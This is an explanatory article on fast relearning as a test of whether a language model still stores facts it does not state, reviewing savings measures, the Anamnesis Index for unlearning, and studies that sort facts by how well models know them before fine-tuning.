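# Fast relearning as a test of whether a language model still stores a fact

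## What it means for a model to store a fact it does not state

Fast relearning is a test of whether a language model still stores a fact it does not state. An experimenter trains the model briefly on the fact, or puts a few solved examples in its prompt, and records how soon it answers correctly. If the model needs much less training than it would for a new fact, the experimenter takes this as a sign that it held the fact all along. The test is useful after unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private details about a person, while keeping the rest. A model that no longer gives out the details may have lost them, or it may still hold them in a form that ordinary questions fail to reach.

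### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, it picks a token, adds it to the input and predicts again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. A model has from a few hundred million to many billions of them.

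Developers set a language model's weights by pretraining. They run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Text about France often has "Paris" after "the capital of France is", so training moves the weights towards predicting "Paris" there. A model stores a fact, in this sense, when its weights link a particular subject to a particular answer. This link, called a binding, differs from general knowledge about the subject or the answer. A model may have learned a lot about Scottish bands and still lack the binding between one band and its bassist. Bindings are not laid out in the weights like rows in a table, so nobody can read them off directly.

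Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that needs less by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000, to about 17.5 million. That is still enough to store a few new facts. So when a model starts stating a fact after LoRA training, this doesn't show that the frozen weights already stored it, because the added matrices may have learned it.

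A test of what a model's weights store has to remove other sources of information. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer used the term "closed-book question answering" for a task in which the model receives only the question, with no article or search tool. An open-book test also supplies a passage that contains the answer.

The result also depends on how the experimenter gets an answer from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Suppose a model gives a right one-word answer a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%. Greedy decoding will produce the wrong word every time, but ten samples will contain the right word about three times. An experimenter using greedy decoding would report that the model does not know the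 fact, and one using sampling would report that it partly knows it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues combined greedy and sampled answers for this reason in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), and graded how well the model knew each fact.

### Three cases behind a wrong answer

When a model names the wrong bassist, its weights may never have held the right one. Perhaps the name did not occur in the pretraining text, or occurred too rarely, or the model was too small to retain it. Even when the text contains an answer, a model may not be able to produce it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat models of several sizes on questions whose answers were in their pretraining text, first closed-book and then with a passage from that text in the prompt. Every model was much more accurate with the passage, so the models had missed many of these answers without it. We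 cannot tell from these scores whether the missed answers had left no trace in the weights or only a trace too weak to use.

A model can also store a fact and fail to retrieve it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in *Inside-Out*, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. They then trained a simple classifier, on separate questions, to judge from a model's internal computations whether a candidate answer was correct. In 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by hand. Overall, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any score they computed from the model's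 output probabilities, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama, so the amount of unstated knowledge seems to vary a good deal between models. Because the classifier is not part of the model, the result shows that the information can be read from the model's internal computations, but not that the model could ever use it.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a simpler probe that needs no access to the model's internals. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But the first token can give the answer away. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues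 therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one of the same answer type to which the model had given about the same probability. In 60 to 67% of questions, against 50% by chance, the model continued the correct token with more confidence than the wrong one. This is well above chance but well below 100%, so some of the corrected errors were probably good guesses.

The remaining possibility is that the model once stated the fact and later training hid it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with invented biographies, so they knew exactly what their model had learned. They pretrained a small transformer (the standard network design for language models) on two sets of made-up people until it recalled every fact. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other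 set collapsed, then partly returned as fine-tuning continued. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the returning answers can only have come from what was still stored in the weights. With more training, recall declined again, slowly and permanently.

In a variant where the new answers overlapped with both old sets, recall of both sets gradually declined, without the collapse and rebound. Later training can therefore erase facts as well as hide them, and Palit and colleagues point out that accuracy at a single moment in training cannot distinguish an erased fact from a hidden one. This damage can occur even when no one is trying to make the model forget. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), found that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it fail on facts it knew before, and that it loses more when the new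 subjects are more similar to the old ones.

A fact is dormant when the model's weights store it but the model does not state it in reply to an ordinary question. The term applies whether or not later training caused the failure.

### How often the fact is there and the answer is wrong

The distinction matters because most wrong answers from large recent models appear to involve facts the models have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) profiled 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sorted the errors into those where the model lacked the fact and those where it had the fact but failed to recall it.

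Calderon and colleagues could not inspect the weights or training data of commercial models, so they had to judge from behaviour alone whether a model had stored, or "encoded", a fact. They recreated the context in which the fact had probably appeared in training. For the Scottish band Love and Money, they gave the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson, and asked it to complete the sentence. In a second task, they replaced the last sentence of the passage with a direct question about the bassist. The model answered each task eight times, and another language model graded the answers. If more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right, they counted the fact as encoded. They switched off thinking, the intermediate text that many models generate before they answer, because a model might use it to work out a fact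 that it had never stored.

A fact counted as known only if the model passed a harder test. The model answered four questions without seeing the passage. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two named the bassist and asked for the band. A majority of its answers to each question had to be correct. Calderon and colleagues ran the questions both with and without thinking.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, two of the strongest models in the study, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. But 26% of all the facts for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5 were encoded and not recalled directly, meaning without thinking. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. The table gives the breakdown for these two models and two open models from Google's Gemma 3 family, as percentages of all facts. Rows add up to slightly less than 100 because models occasionally answered correctly, with thinking, on facts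 that had failed the encoding test.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The smallest model lacks most of the facts, while GPT-5 stores most of them. About three quarters of GPT-5's remaining errors are failures of recall. A larger model or more data can supply missing facts, but fixing failures of recall requires better access to facts the model already stores.

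Some of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks that supply around a hundred words of helpful context, but as unknown if the model fails any one of four questions asked without that context. Much of the gap also comes from reverse questions. Among the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed the two direct questions 82.9% of the time and the two reverse questions 74% of the time. If "dormant" means that a model fails a direct question, then about 17% of GPT-5's encoded facts qualify, which is still a lot but roughly half of what the headline figure suggests.

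A more serious doubt is whether the encoding test detects storage at all. A hundred words about a Glasgow band narrow the possible answers, so a model might complete the passage by educated guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts with guessable answers when they built the benchmark. They also raised the passing mark from half of the answers to 99%, and the strongest models still encoded nearly everything, but a model that confidently made the same correct guess every time would still pass. The results with thinking turned on are better evidence that the test detects storage. In models trained to think before answering, thinking led to correct answers for 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and for at most 20% of those that were not encoded. So the test result predicts how often thinking helps, which the test itself does not measure. Calderon and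 colleagues concede that reasoning from related facts would produce part of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may well lack related ones too, but they consider recall the simpler explanation for facts that need no chain of reasoning.

Dormant facts also seem to be more common among less popular topics. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the popular group and only 63.3% in the obscure one. A closed-book test is therefore most likely to misclassify obscure facts as missing. The benchmark consists entirely of Wikipedia facts, which are fairly prominent, so the proportions may be different for other kinds of text.

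### The inference from fast relearning

The encoding test needs a passage close to the one the model saw in training, and it works only if that passage still elicits the answer. It may not if later training has changed how the model responds to the subject. Brief training avoids the need for the original passage. The experimenter trains the model on the fact and measures how long the model takes to learn it.

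A model that has never stored a fact must learn the link between subject and answer from scratch, which should take many passes over the example, while a model whose weights already contain the link needs only enough change to make the answer its top choice again. Palit and colleagues cite some direct evidence for this, earlier work in which brief training on a few old examples reversed hidden forgetting. So if a fact returns after very little training, the model probably already stored it. "Very little" is relative to the training needed for a fact known to be new, and the difference is measured as savings, the share of the training effort that earlier learning makes unnecessary. Alternatively, the model may never have stored the fact but learned it quickly because the training supplied the answer and the model's related knowledge made it easy to learn.

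## How relearning speed is measured

### Savings in memory research

The savings measure comes from the study of human memory. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them. He measured retention as the share of learning time he saved the second time. In *Memory* (1885), he observed that forgetting is gradual and that fading ideas come back "only with difficulty and in part". A recall test measures such partial memories poorly because it gives a zero both to a list someone almost remembers and to one they have never seen, but relearning can distinguish the two.

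Recognition tests are more sensitive than recall tests, since people who cannot produce an answer often pick it out when they see it. In 1978 the American psychologist Thomas Nelson reported savings even for items that people failed to recognise. Groninger and Groninger (1980) extended his work in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*. Their subjects learned 20 number-noun pairs and returned two, three or four weeks later for recall and recognition tests. For the relearning stage, the experimenters kept some of the pairs that subjects had failed to retrieve and re-paired the numbers and nouns in others. The subjects had already seen every number and noun, so faster learning of the unchanged pairs would point to a memory of the link itself, which is the human counterpart of a binding.

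An experimenter knows how long the first learning took if it happened in the laboratory, but not if the fact is general knowledge. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (1984), Nelson, Gerler and Narens asked people questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" and used relearning as one of their tests on the answers that people could not recall. Nobody knows how much effort each person originally spent learning that the answer is Canberra, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else. The same problem arises with a language model that learned a fact from its pretraining text.

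### Savings in early neural networks

Neural networks can forget so abruptly that some psychologists doubted their value as models of human memory. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on one set of sums and then on another, and it soon failed most of the first set, an effect they called catastrophic interference. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the simulation and then checked whether the network had really lost the sums by measuring savings, the reduction in training needed to relearn them.

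Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network on 16 sums involving the number 1 for 40 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. It answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 16 sums involving 2. After one epoch, it got an average of 8.6 of the old sums right, and after five epochs 2.8. After 40 epochs on the 2s, they trained it on a mixture of the old 1s and sums involving 3 that it had never seen. Accuracy on the 1s rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three epochs and to 97.5% in five.

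Over the first five epochs of retraining, Hetherington and Seidenberg's network did about as well on the 3s, which were new to it, as on the 1s, which it had learned before. Its early speed on the 1s was therefore not strong evidence that it still stored those sums. Across the first 25 epochs, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the 1s. A control network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily, so the 1s had no built-in advantage.

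Relearning can also restore items that the network does not practise. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings until it knew them perfectly. They disturbed these memories by training it on five new pairs, then retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in retraining, the unpractised pairs improved almost as much as the practised ones, even when the network practised only ten. The pairs were random, so knowing one gave no clue to another. Hinton and Plaut reasoned that each pair is spread over many connections, and that practising a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. For a simpler network, they calculated that after retraining on half the pairs, an unpractised pair should at first improve about 94% as much as a practised one. Each connection in their network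 had a slow weight and a quickly fading one, but they point out that the analysis also holds for ordinary networks with one weight per connection.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, turned this effect into a measure. A network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets both. The experimenter records its error on the first set, retrains it on the second set to its old level of performance, and records its error on the first set again. The amount of free-lunch learning is the drop in error on the first set, which received no retraining.

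A network might also improve on unpractised items because they share a pattern with the practised ones. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated this generalisation, which does not depend on the original learning, from recovery, which does. They found recovery without any generalisation in networks with hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. When they varied the learning conditions, the amount of recovery changed with how far the weights had moved back towards the values they had after the original learning.

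Even training on unrelated material can improve recall a little. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, used the same kind of network and the same hundred-pair task as Hinton and Plaut, but after the disturbance they trained the network on five unrelated pairs. After one epoch, recall of the original hundred had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63%), but after the fifth epoch fewer than half of the runs still showed an improvement. When they disturbed the weights with random noise, 65% of runs improved after one epoch, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs. Harvey and Stone explain that forgetting moves the weights away from a good setting, and in a space with very many dimensions a step towards an unrelated point will usually bring them slightly closer to that setting at first. They did not report how much the runs improved, so the gains may have been tiny. Still,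 a small early rise in recall during a relearning test does not prove that the lesson itself caused it. An experimenter can check by training a copy of the model on unrelated material for the same number of steps.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, measured relearning over many rounds. They taught an image-recognition network ten yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a red object. In each round they added one task and trained the network on a mixture of old and new tasks until it reached 95% accuracy on every task, using pictures it had not trained on. The more often the network had relearned a task, the fewer training examples it needed to get back to 95%. The decline roughly followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. From the third task onwards, however, new tasks also became steadily easier to learn.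 Comparing relearning in round ten with first learning in round one would therefore overstate savings, because some of the gain is general skill that would also speed up learning a new task.

### Calculating savings

For a neural network, training steps take the place of Ebbinghaus's learning time:

savings = (baseline steps − relearning steps) / baseline steps

Suppose a model cannot name the bassist of Love and Money. An experimenter trains one copy on a sentence that names Bobby Paterson as the bassist, and the copy first answers correctly after 10 steps. Another copy learns the bassist of an invented band, whose name is about as long, and needs 40 steps. The savings score is (40 − 10) / 40, or 75%. A score of 0% means the model learned the old fact no faster than the new one. A negative score means it learned the old fact more slowly, perhaps because it first had to overcome a wrong answer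 it had learned earlier.

An experimenter can also fix the amount of training and compare performance at the end. Davidson and Mozer reported both the number of trials to 95% accuracy and the accuracy after 22,500 trials. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) compared facts that a model had once learned with matched facts that it had not, using a finer scale than accuracy. For each fact, he converted the probability p that the model assigned to the correct answer among eight candidates into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and averaged the rise in log-odds after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates to the weights. He measured each rise from the fact's own starting log-odds, so a higher start did not in itself increase the score. A higher start could still make a fact faster to learn, and Zhou ran separate analyses to adjust for this.

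### Choices that change the number

The criterion has a large effect on measured savings. In the example, the model counts as having learned a fact when the right answer first becomes its top choice. If the experimenter instead requires a probability of 90%, and both copies need another 20 steps to reach it, the counts become 30 and 60. Savings fall from 75% to 50%, although earlier learning still saves 30 steps. A criterion based on the first correct answer also counts lucky guesses that disappear at the next step. If the experimenter tests the model only every ten steps, they will record ten steps for a fact that returned after two.

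The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. If it is too high, a single step may teach the model any fact, old or new, and savings disappear. If it is too low, neither old nor new facts reach the criterion within the budget. The best time to measure savings also differs between experiments. In Zhou's test, the advantage of the old facts was largest in the first few updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth, as both kinds of fact approached the ceiling. In the arithmetic network, the two sets did about equally well at first and separated later. An experimenter who measures only once could miss savings in either case.

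Step counts from full fine-tuning and LoRA are not comparable, because only full fine-tuning can adjust the weights that may hold the old fact. Most training programs keep a running average of recent adjustments, which carries momentum from one step to the next. Zhou reset this average for each fact, so leftover momentum from earlier training could not speed up relearning of one fact more than another.

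Batch composition is the mix of examples used for each update. When a model trains on many facts together, an update for one fact can help or hurt the others, so the measured speed depends on the whole mix. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught a model the identifier codes of medical terms, training on 800 facts at once. Zhou ran a separate relearning test for each fact. The table compares the two studies' main settings.

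| Setting | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights |
| Training method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| Learning rate | Starts at 0.00001, then varies | Constant at 0.00001 |
| Facts in each run | 800, in batches of 32 examples | 1 |
| Training wordings per fact | 5 | 2 |
| Criterion for learning | First correct top-choice answer | 90% probability among eight candidates |
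| Unit of training | Epoch | Single update |

One epoch in the first study contains 4,000 examples, or 125 updates. A model that recovers a fact after one epoch in that study has therefore had far more retraining than a model that recovers a fact after one update in the second study.

A model that answers only the exact question it trained on may have memorised a string of words, so the experimenter has to test for the fact with wordings not used in training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained on five paraphrases of each question to make the model less dependent on phrasing. Zhou used separate sets of wordings for the original training, the tests of forgetting, the relearning and the tests during relearning.

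Savings are measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters most. Ebbinghaus compared relearning each list with his own first learning of it. The equivalent for a network is the number of steps it took to learn the fact the first time, but the network may have become a better learner since then, as Davidson and Mozer's did. For a fact from pretraining, no such count exists. A model trained the same way but without the fact gives the cleanest baseline, but for a large language model this would mean repeating all of pretraining. The option that needs the least compute is a matched new fact in the same model, like the 3s in the arithmetic network or the invented band in the example. If the new fact has a longer answer or a stranger name, it will take more steps to learn, and the experimenter will mistake the extra difficulty for savings. Matching the answer type and length is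 fairly easy, but matching how much the model has already learned about the subject is much harder.

### Following many facts at once

Savings on one fact are noisy, so experimenters usually train on hundreds. The model may not learn some of them before training ends. Time-to-event analysis, also called survival analysis, handles these cases. In a relearning test, the event is the first correct answer, and time is measured in steps or epochs.

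In an invented experiment, a model has 20 epochs to learn ten facts. It first answers one fact correctly in epoch 1, two in epoch 2, one in epoch 3, one in epoch 5, two in epoch 8 and one in epoch 12. It never gets the other two right. The accumulation curve, F(t), gives the share of facts the model has learned by epoch t. It is 10% after one epoch, 30% after two, 70% after eight and 80% from epoch 12 to the end. Its slope is the speed of learning at each moment, which Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call accumulation velocity. The slope is 20 percentage points per epoch between epochs 1 and 2, and 2.5 points per epoch between epochs 8 and 12.

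The two remaining facts are censored, meaning the experimenter knows only that they would take more than 20 epochs. Leaving them out gives an average of about 5 epochs for the eight learned facts, which makes learning look faster than it was. Counting them as 20 gives an average of 8.1, which is still too low, because they might have needed 50 epochs or might never have been learned. Time-to-event methods account for the 20 epochs without learning and don't guess how much longer these facts would have taken. Facts that the model already answers correctly before training need separate treatment because there is no learning left to time. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi censored these at epoch 0.

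Researchers compare two groups of facts by their hazard, the chance that the model learns a fact in the next epoch if it has not learned it yet. In the example, the model learns two facts in epoch 2, when nine are left, so the hazard is 22%. It also learns two in epoch 8, when only five are left, so the hazard is 40%. The hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. If the model learns 30% of the remaining dormant facts in every epoch and 10% of the remaining new ones, the ratio is 3. At those rates it would need 3.3 epochs on average to learn a dormant fact and 10 to learn a new one, so the savings are 67%.

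Researchers usually estimate the hazard ratio with a Cox model, which combines evidence from all epochs and can adjust for other differences between facts, such as how often a term appears in published articles. The basic model assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that this assumption failed on their data, so they treat their hazard ratios as averages over the 20 epochs. An average ratio shows which facts the language model tends to learn sooner, but researchers can't convert it precisely into savings.

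### The Anamnesis Index

In work on image classifiers, relearning speed has its own score, the Anamnesis Index, which takes its name from the Greek word for recollection. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues introduced it in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2023) to check whether a classifier had really lost a class of images, such as all pictures of cats. The experimenter retrains the unlearned classifier on the forget set and counts the steps until its accuracy on that class comes within a chosen margin of what the original classifier achieved. A second classifier, which trained from scratch on the retain set alone and so never saw a cat, goes through the same retraining. The index is the ratio of the two counts:

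Anamnesis Index = steps for the unlearned model / steps for the never-exposed model

A value near 1 means that the unlearned classifier relearns cats at the same speed as one never trained on them, which is the goal of unlearning. A value well below 1 suggests that it has kept some information about cats. In the earlier example, 10 steps against 40 give an index of 0.25, which is equivalent to savings of 75%, because savings equal one minus the index when both use the same baseline. A value well above 1 means that the unlearned classifier learns more slowly than one starting fresh. Unlearning has then probably damaged the network or left it in an unusual state, and an observer might be able to tell that something was removed.

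The index is defined by comparison with a model never exposed to the data, which rules out easier comparisons but means training a second model without that data. This is practical for a small image classifier but usually not for a large language model, so experimenters have to use smaller models or matched new facts instead.

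## How fast models fit facts they know, half know and do not know

Researchers don't know how a model encountered each fact in pretraining, so they test what it knows before training it further. They ask it each question many times, group the facts by how often it answers correctly, then train it on all the facts together and compare how quickly it learns each group.

### Sorting facts before training

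Several of these studies use or adapt the sorting method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues wanted to find out whether teaching a model new facts makes it give wrong answers about old ones, so they had to establish which facts were new to it. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and questions from Wikidata, a public database in which each entry links a subject to an answer through a relation such as "place of birth". They picked 12 relations at random, including spouses, capitals and record labels.

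The method, called SliCK, uses ten prompts for each question. Each prompt contains four solved examples of the same relation, drawn at random, followed by the question. The model gives one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt, or 170 answers per question. An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer exactly. SliCK then puts each fact into one of four categories.

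| Category | When the model gives the right answer | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | In all ten greedy answers | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | In some greedy answers but not all | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | In no greedy answer, but in at least one sampled answer | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
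| Unknown | In none of the 170 answers | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

WeaklyKnown facts are the closest to dormant facts, because the model's top answer is never right but the model sometimes produces the right one.

SliCK's categories are imprecise. A model that knows nothing about Scott McGrew could still guess "journalist" once in 160 samples, because the number of common occupations is limited, and SliCK would then count the fact as WeaklyKnown. Guessing may partly explain why the shares differ so much between relations. Only 5% of the training questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, against 53% of those about birthplaces. Exact matching also rejects some correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed the exact match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more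 or less specific than the reference. So the Unknown category contains some facts that the model states correctly in other words.

The size of the search also affects which facts are labeled "Unknown". When the researchers sorted the facts with fewer than ten prompts, the model later answered more of the "Unknown" test questions correctly, because the smaller search had missed facts that the model knew. A search larger than 170 answers would presumably find a few more.

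### Known facts first, unknown facts later

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions that had different shares of Unknown facts but the same mix of relations. Otherwise, the known facts would have come mostly from easy questions about countries and the unknown ones mostly from hard questions about birthplaces, and any difference in speed might have been due to the type of question. They updated all the weights and trained for 50 epochs.

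In the set that was half known and half unknown, accuracy on the known facts rose quickly, while accuracy on the unknown facts lagged far behind. The model did best on a separate set of development questions after 5 to 10 epochs, which is called the early-stopping point. By then, in every mixture, the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs, it answered every training question correctly.

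These curves combine HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts into one group, and Gekhman and colleagues base their conclusions on that group. An appendix plots each category separately but gives no numbers for the curves, so the study does not report how much sooner a model learns a WeaklyKnown fact than an Unknown one, which is the comparison closest to a relearning test.

Combining the categories also makes the gap harder to interpret. A model already answers a HighlyKnown question correctly whenever the prompt contains solved examples, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to answer the bare question in the expected format. HighlyKnown facts make up 24% of the data and known facts 64%, so more than a third of the known facts are HighlyKnown. Some of the gap between the two curves therefore comes from the difference between learning a format and learning a fact.

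*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* shows this more clearly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, using only the two extremes, 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The smallest model reached near-perfect accuracy on the known facts within one or two epochs, and the larger ones did so within a few. Accuracy on the unknown facts rose only after that, reaching 95% in the smallest model by the end. During the early stage, the smallest model also reached 93% on known facts that were not in the training set. It could not have learned those answers from the training, so the early gain must have come from learning the format.

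The amount of training in an epoch differs between the two studies. At Kaplan and colleagues' batch size of 16, one epoch on 16,000 questions is 1,000 updates to the weights. At the PaLM study's batch size of 128, one epoch is 48 updates, so its early-stopping point falls between about 240 and 480 updates. The later study also used a learning rate five times as high. The studies can still be compared on the order in which the models learned the facts.

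Kaplan and colleagues also separated the two stages by choosing which weights to train. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Many researchers think facts are mainly stored in the feed-forward layers. When the team trained only the attention layers of the smallest model, it reached 95% on the known facts and 1% on the unknown ones, although it trained on both. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94% of the unknown facts, almost as many as with full fine-tuning.

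### What a model loses while it learns

The damage that new facts do to old ones affects how an experimenter should run a relearning test. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to accuracy on test questions that the model never trained on:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of training set that is known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and fitted)

For the half-and-half set, the equation predicts that fitting all the Unknown facts lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early-stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Training on Unknown facts alone did much more harm, lowering accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions from 95.6% at the early-stopping point to 55.8% by the end of training.

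In the newer models, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by 11 to 15 points as the models learned the unknown facts, but stayed stable when the researchers left the unknown facts out. Kaplan and colleagues cut the drop in the smallest model from 15 points to 2 with self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of a copy saved after the first epoch. The model still learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

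To measure how much the similarity between new and old subjects matters, Kaplan and colleagues invented 10,000 places and assigned each to a real country. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 points. When the names were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", it fell by 2.1. With a million invented places, the losses were 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. Their explanation treats the model's store of facts as a matrix that links an internal representation of each subject, its key, to an answer. One update on a new fact shifts the scores for an old subject by

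shift = learning rate × (term that depends on the new answer) × (overlap between the two keys)

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two keys overlap a good deal, while teaching it the same thing about a random code barely affects Milan. An old fact survives if its lead over the best wrong answer exceeds the accumulated shifts. Half-known facts presumably have a smaller lead, and accuracy on them did fall further. In the smallest model, it fell by 21 points on MaybeKnown facts outside the training set, compared with 13 points on HighlyKnown facts over the same comparison.

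The smallest model answered about 15 to 17% of WeaklyKnown facts correctly before fine-tuning, 4 to 5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts, and about 14% after training on the mixture with unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-stored facts tunes the model to retrieve those and makes weaker ones harder to retrieve. If they are right, an experimenter who uses a few epochs of ordinary question-and-answer training to teach the format before a relearning test could make dormant facts harder to retrieve.

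An experimenter who measures how fast a model fits many facts in one run faces all of these effects at once. Testing each fact on a fresh copy of the model avoids this but takes more computation.

### Facts with a known history

Sorting facts by sampled answers is a substitute for knowing what the model saw in pretraining. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) knew what their model had seen because, for *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained a small transformer from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested it with new wordings.

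Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on new ones. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the old people collapsed, and it learned very little about the new people without much longer training. Mixing old biographies into the new training set reduced the final loss but did not prevent the early collapse. They attribute the slow start to overconfidence. By the end of pretraining, the model gave confident wrong answers about people it had not seen, and fine-tuning had to undo that confidence before the model could learn the right answers. New facts may therefore be slow to learn partly because the model is already confident in a wrong answer, and an unlearned model that is not confident in any answer might not be slowed in this way.

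In another run, Zucchet and colleagues made 8,000 people appear more often in pretraining than the remaining 120,000. The model learned the frequent people well and got about 50% of the attributes right for the rest. When they fine-tuned it on the rarer people, accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that fine-tuning on new people had caused. The gain came from facts that the model had seen but failed to state, the kind of facts a relearning test should detect. But the researchers measured the group as a whole, so their figures do not separate weakly stored facts from facts learned afresh through the extra repetitions. When they trained a model on successive groups of new people, each group was easier to learn than the last until the falling learning rate slowed progress. Davidson and Mozer saw the same kind of general improvement in image recognition.

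The gap between frequent and rare people suggests that storage comes in degrees. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, give this a precise form for a transformer with a single layer. They define the salience of a fact as

S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s)

where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors that represent the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix of weights that links them. The larger S is, the more strongly the subject alone points to the answer. The model can still answer wrongly if it pays too little attention to the subject and too much to the wording of the question. An error occurs when the attention on the subject is at or below d / S, where d is a constant. A fact with twice the salience can therefore withstand half the attention. The matrix W is the same in both cases, so a fact can disappear from the answers while the weights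 that hold it stay unchanged.

Ghosal and colleagues measured accuracy after fine-tuning, not how quickly the model learned each fact. On three benchmarks, fine-tuning on the better-known half of a set of questions gave accuracy 4 to 7 points higher than fine-tuning on the less well-known half. In their simulation, the difference appeared even when the model could recite every fact in its original form. A yes-or-no test of whether a model knows a fact would miss this variation. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter (2025)* uses a cruder scale than SliCK. It has three categories, for facts that a model answers correctly with all, some or none of its example prompts, so it does not separate facts that are sometimes the top choice from facts that only sampling reveals.

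### Timing half-known facts one by one

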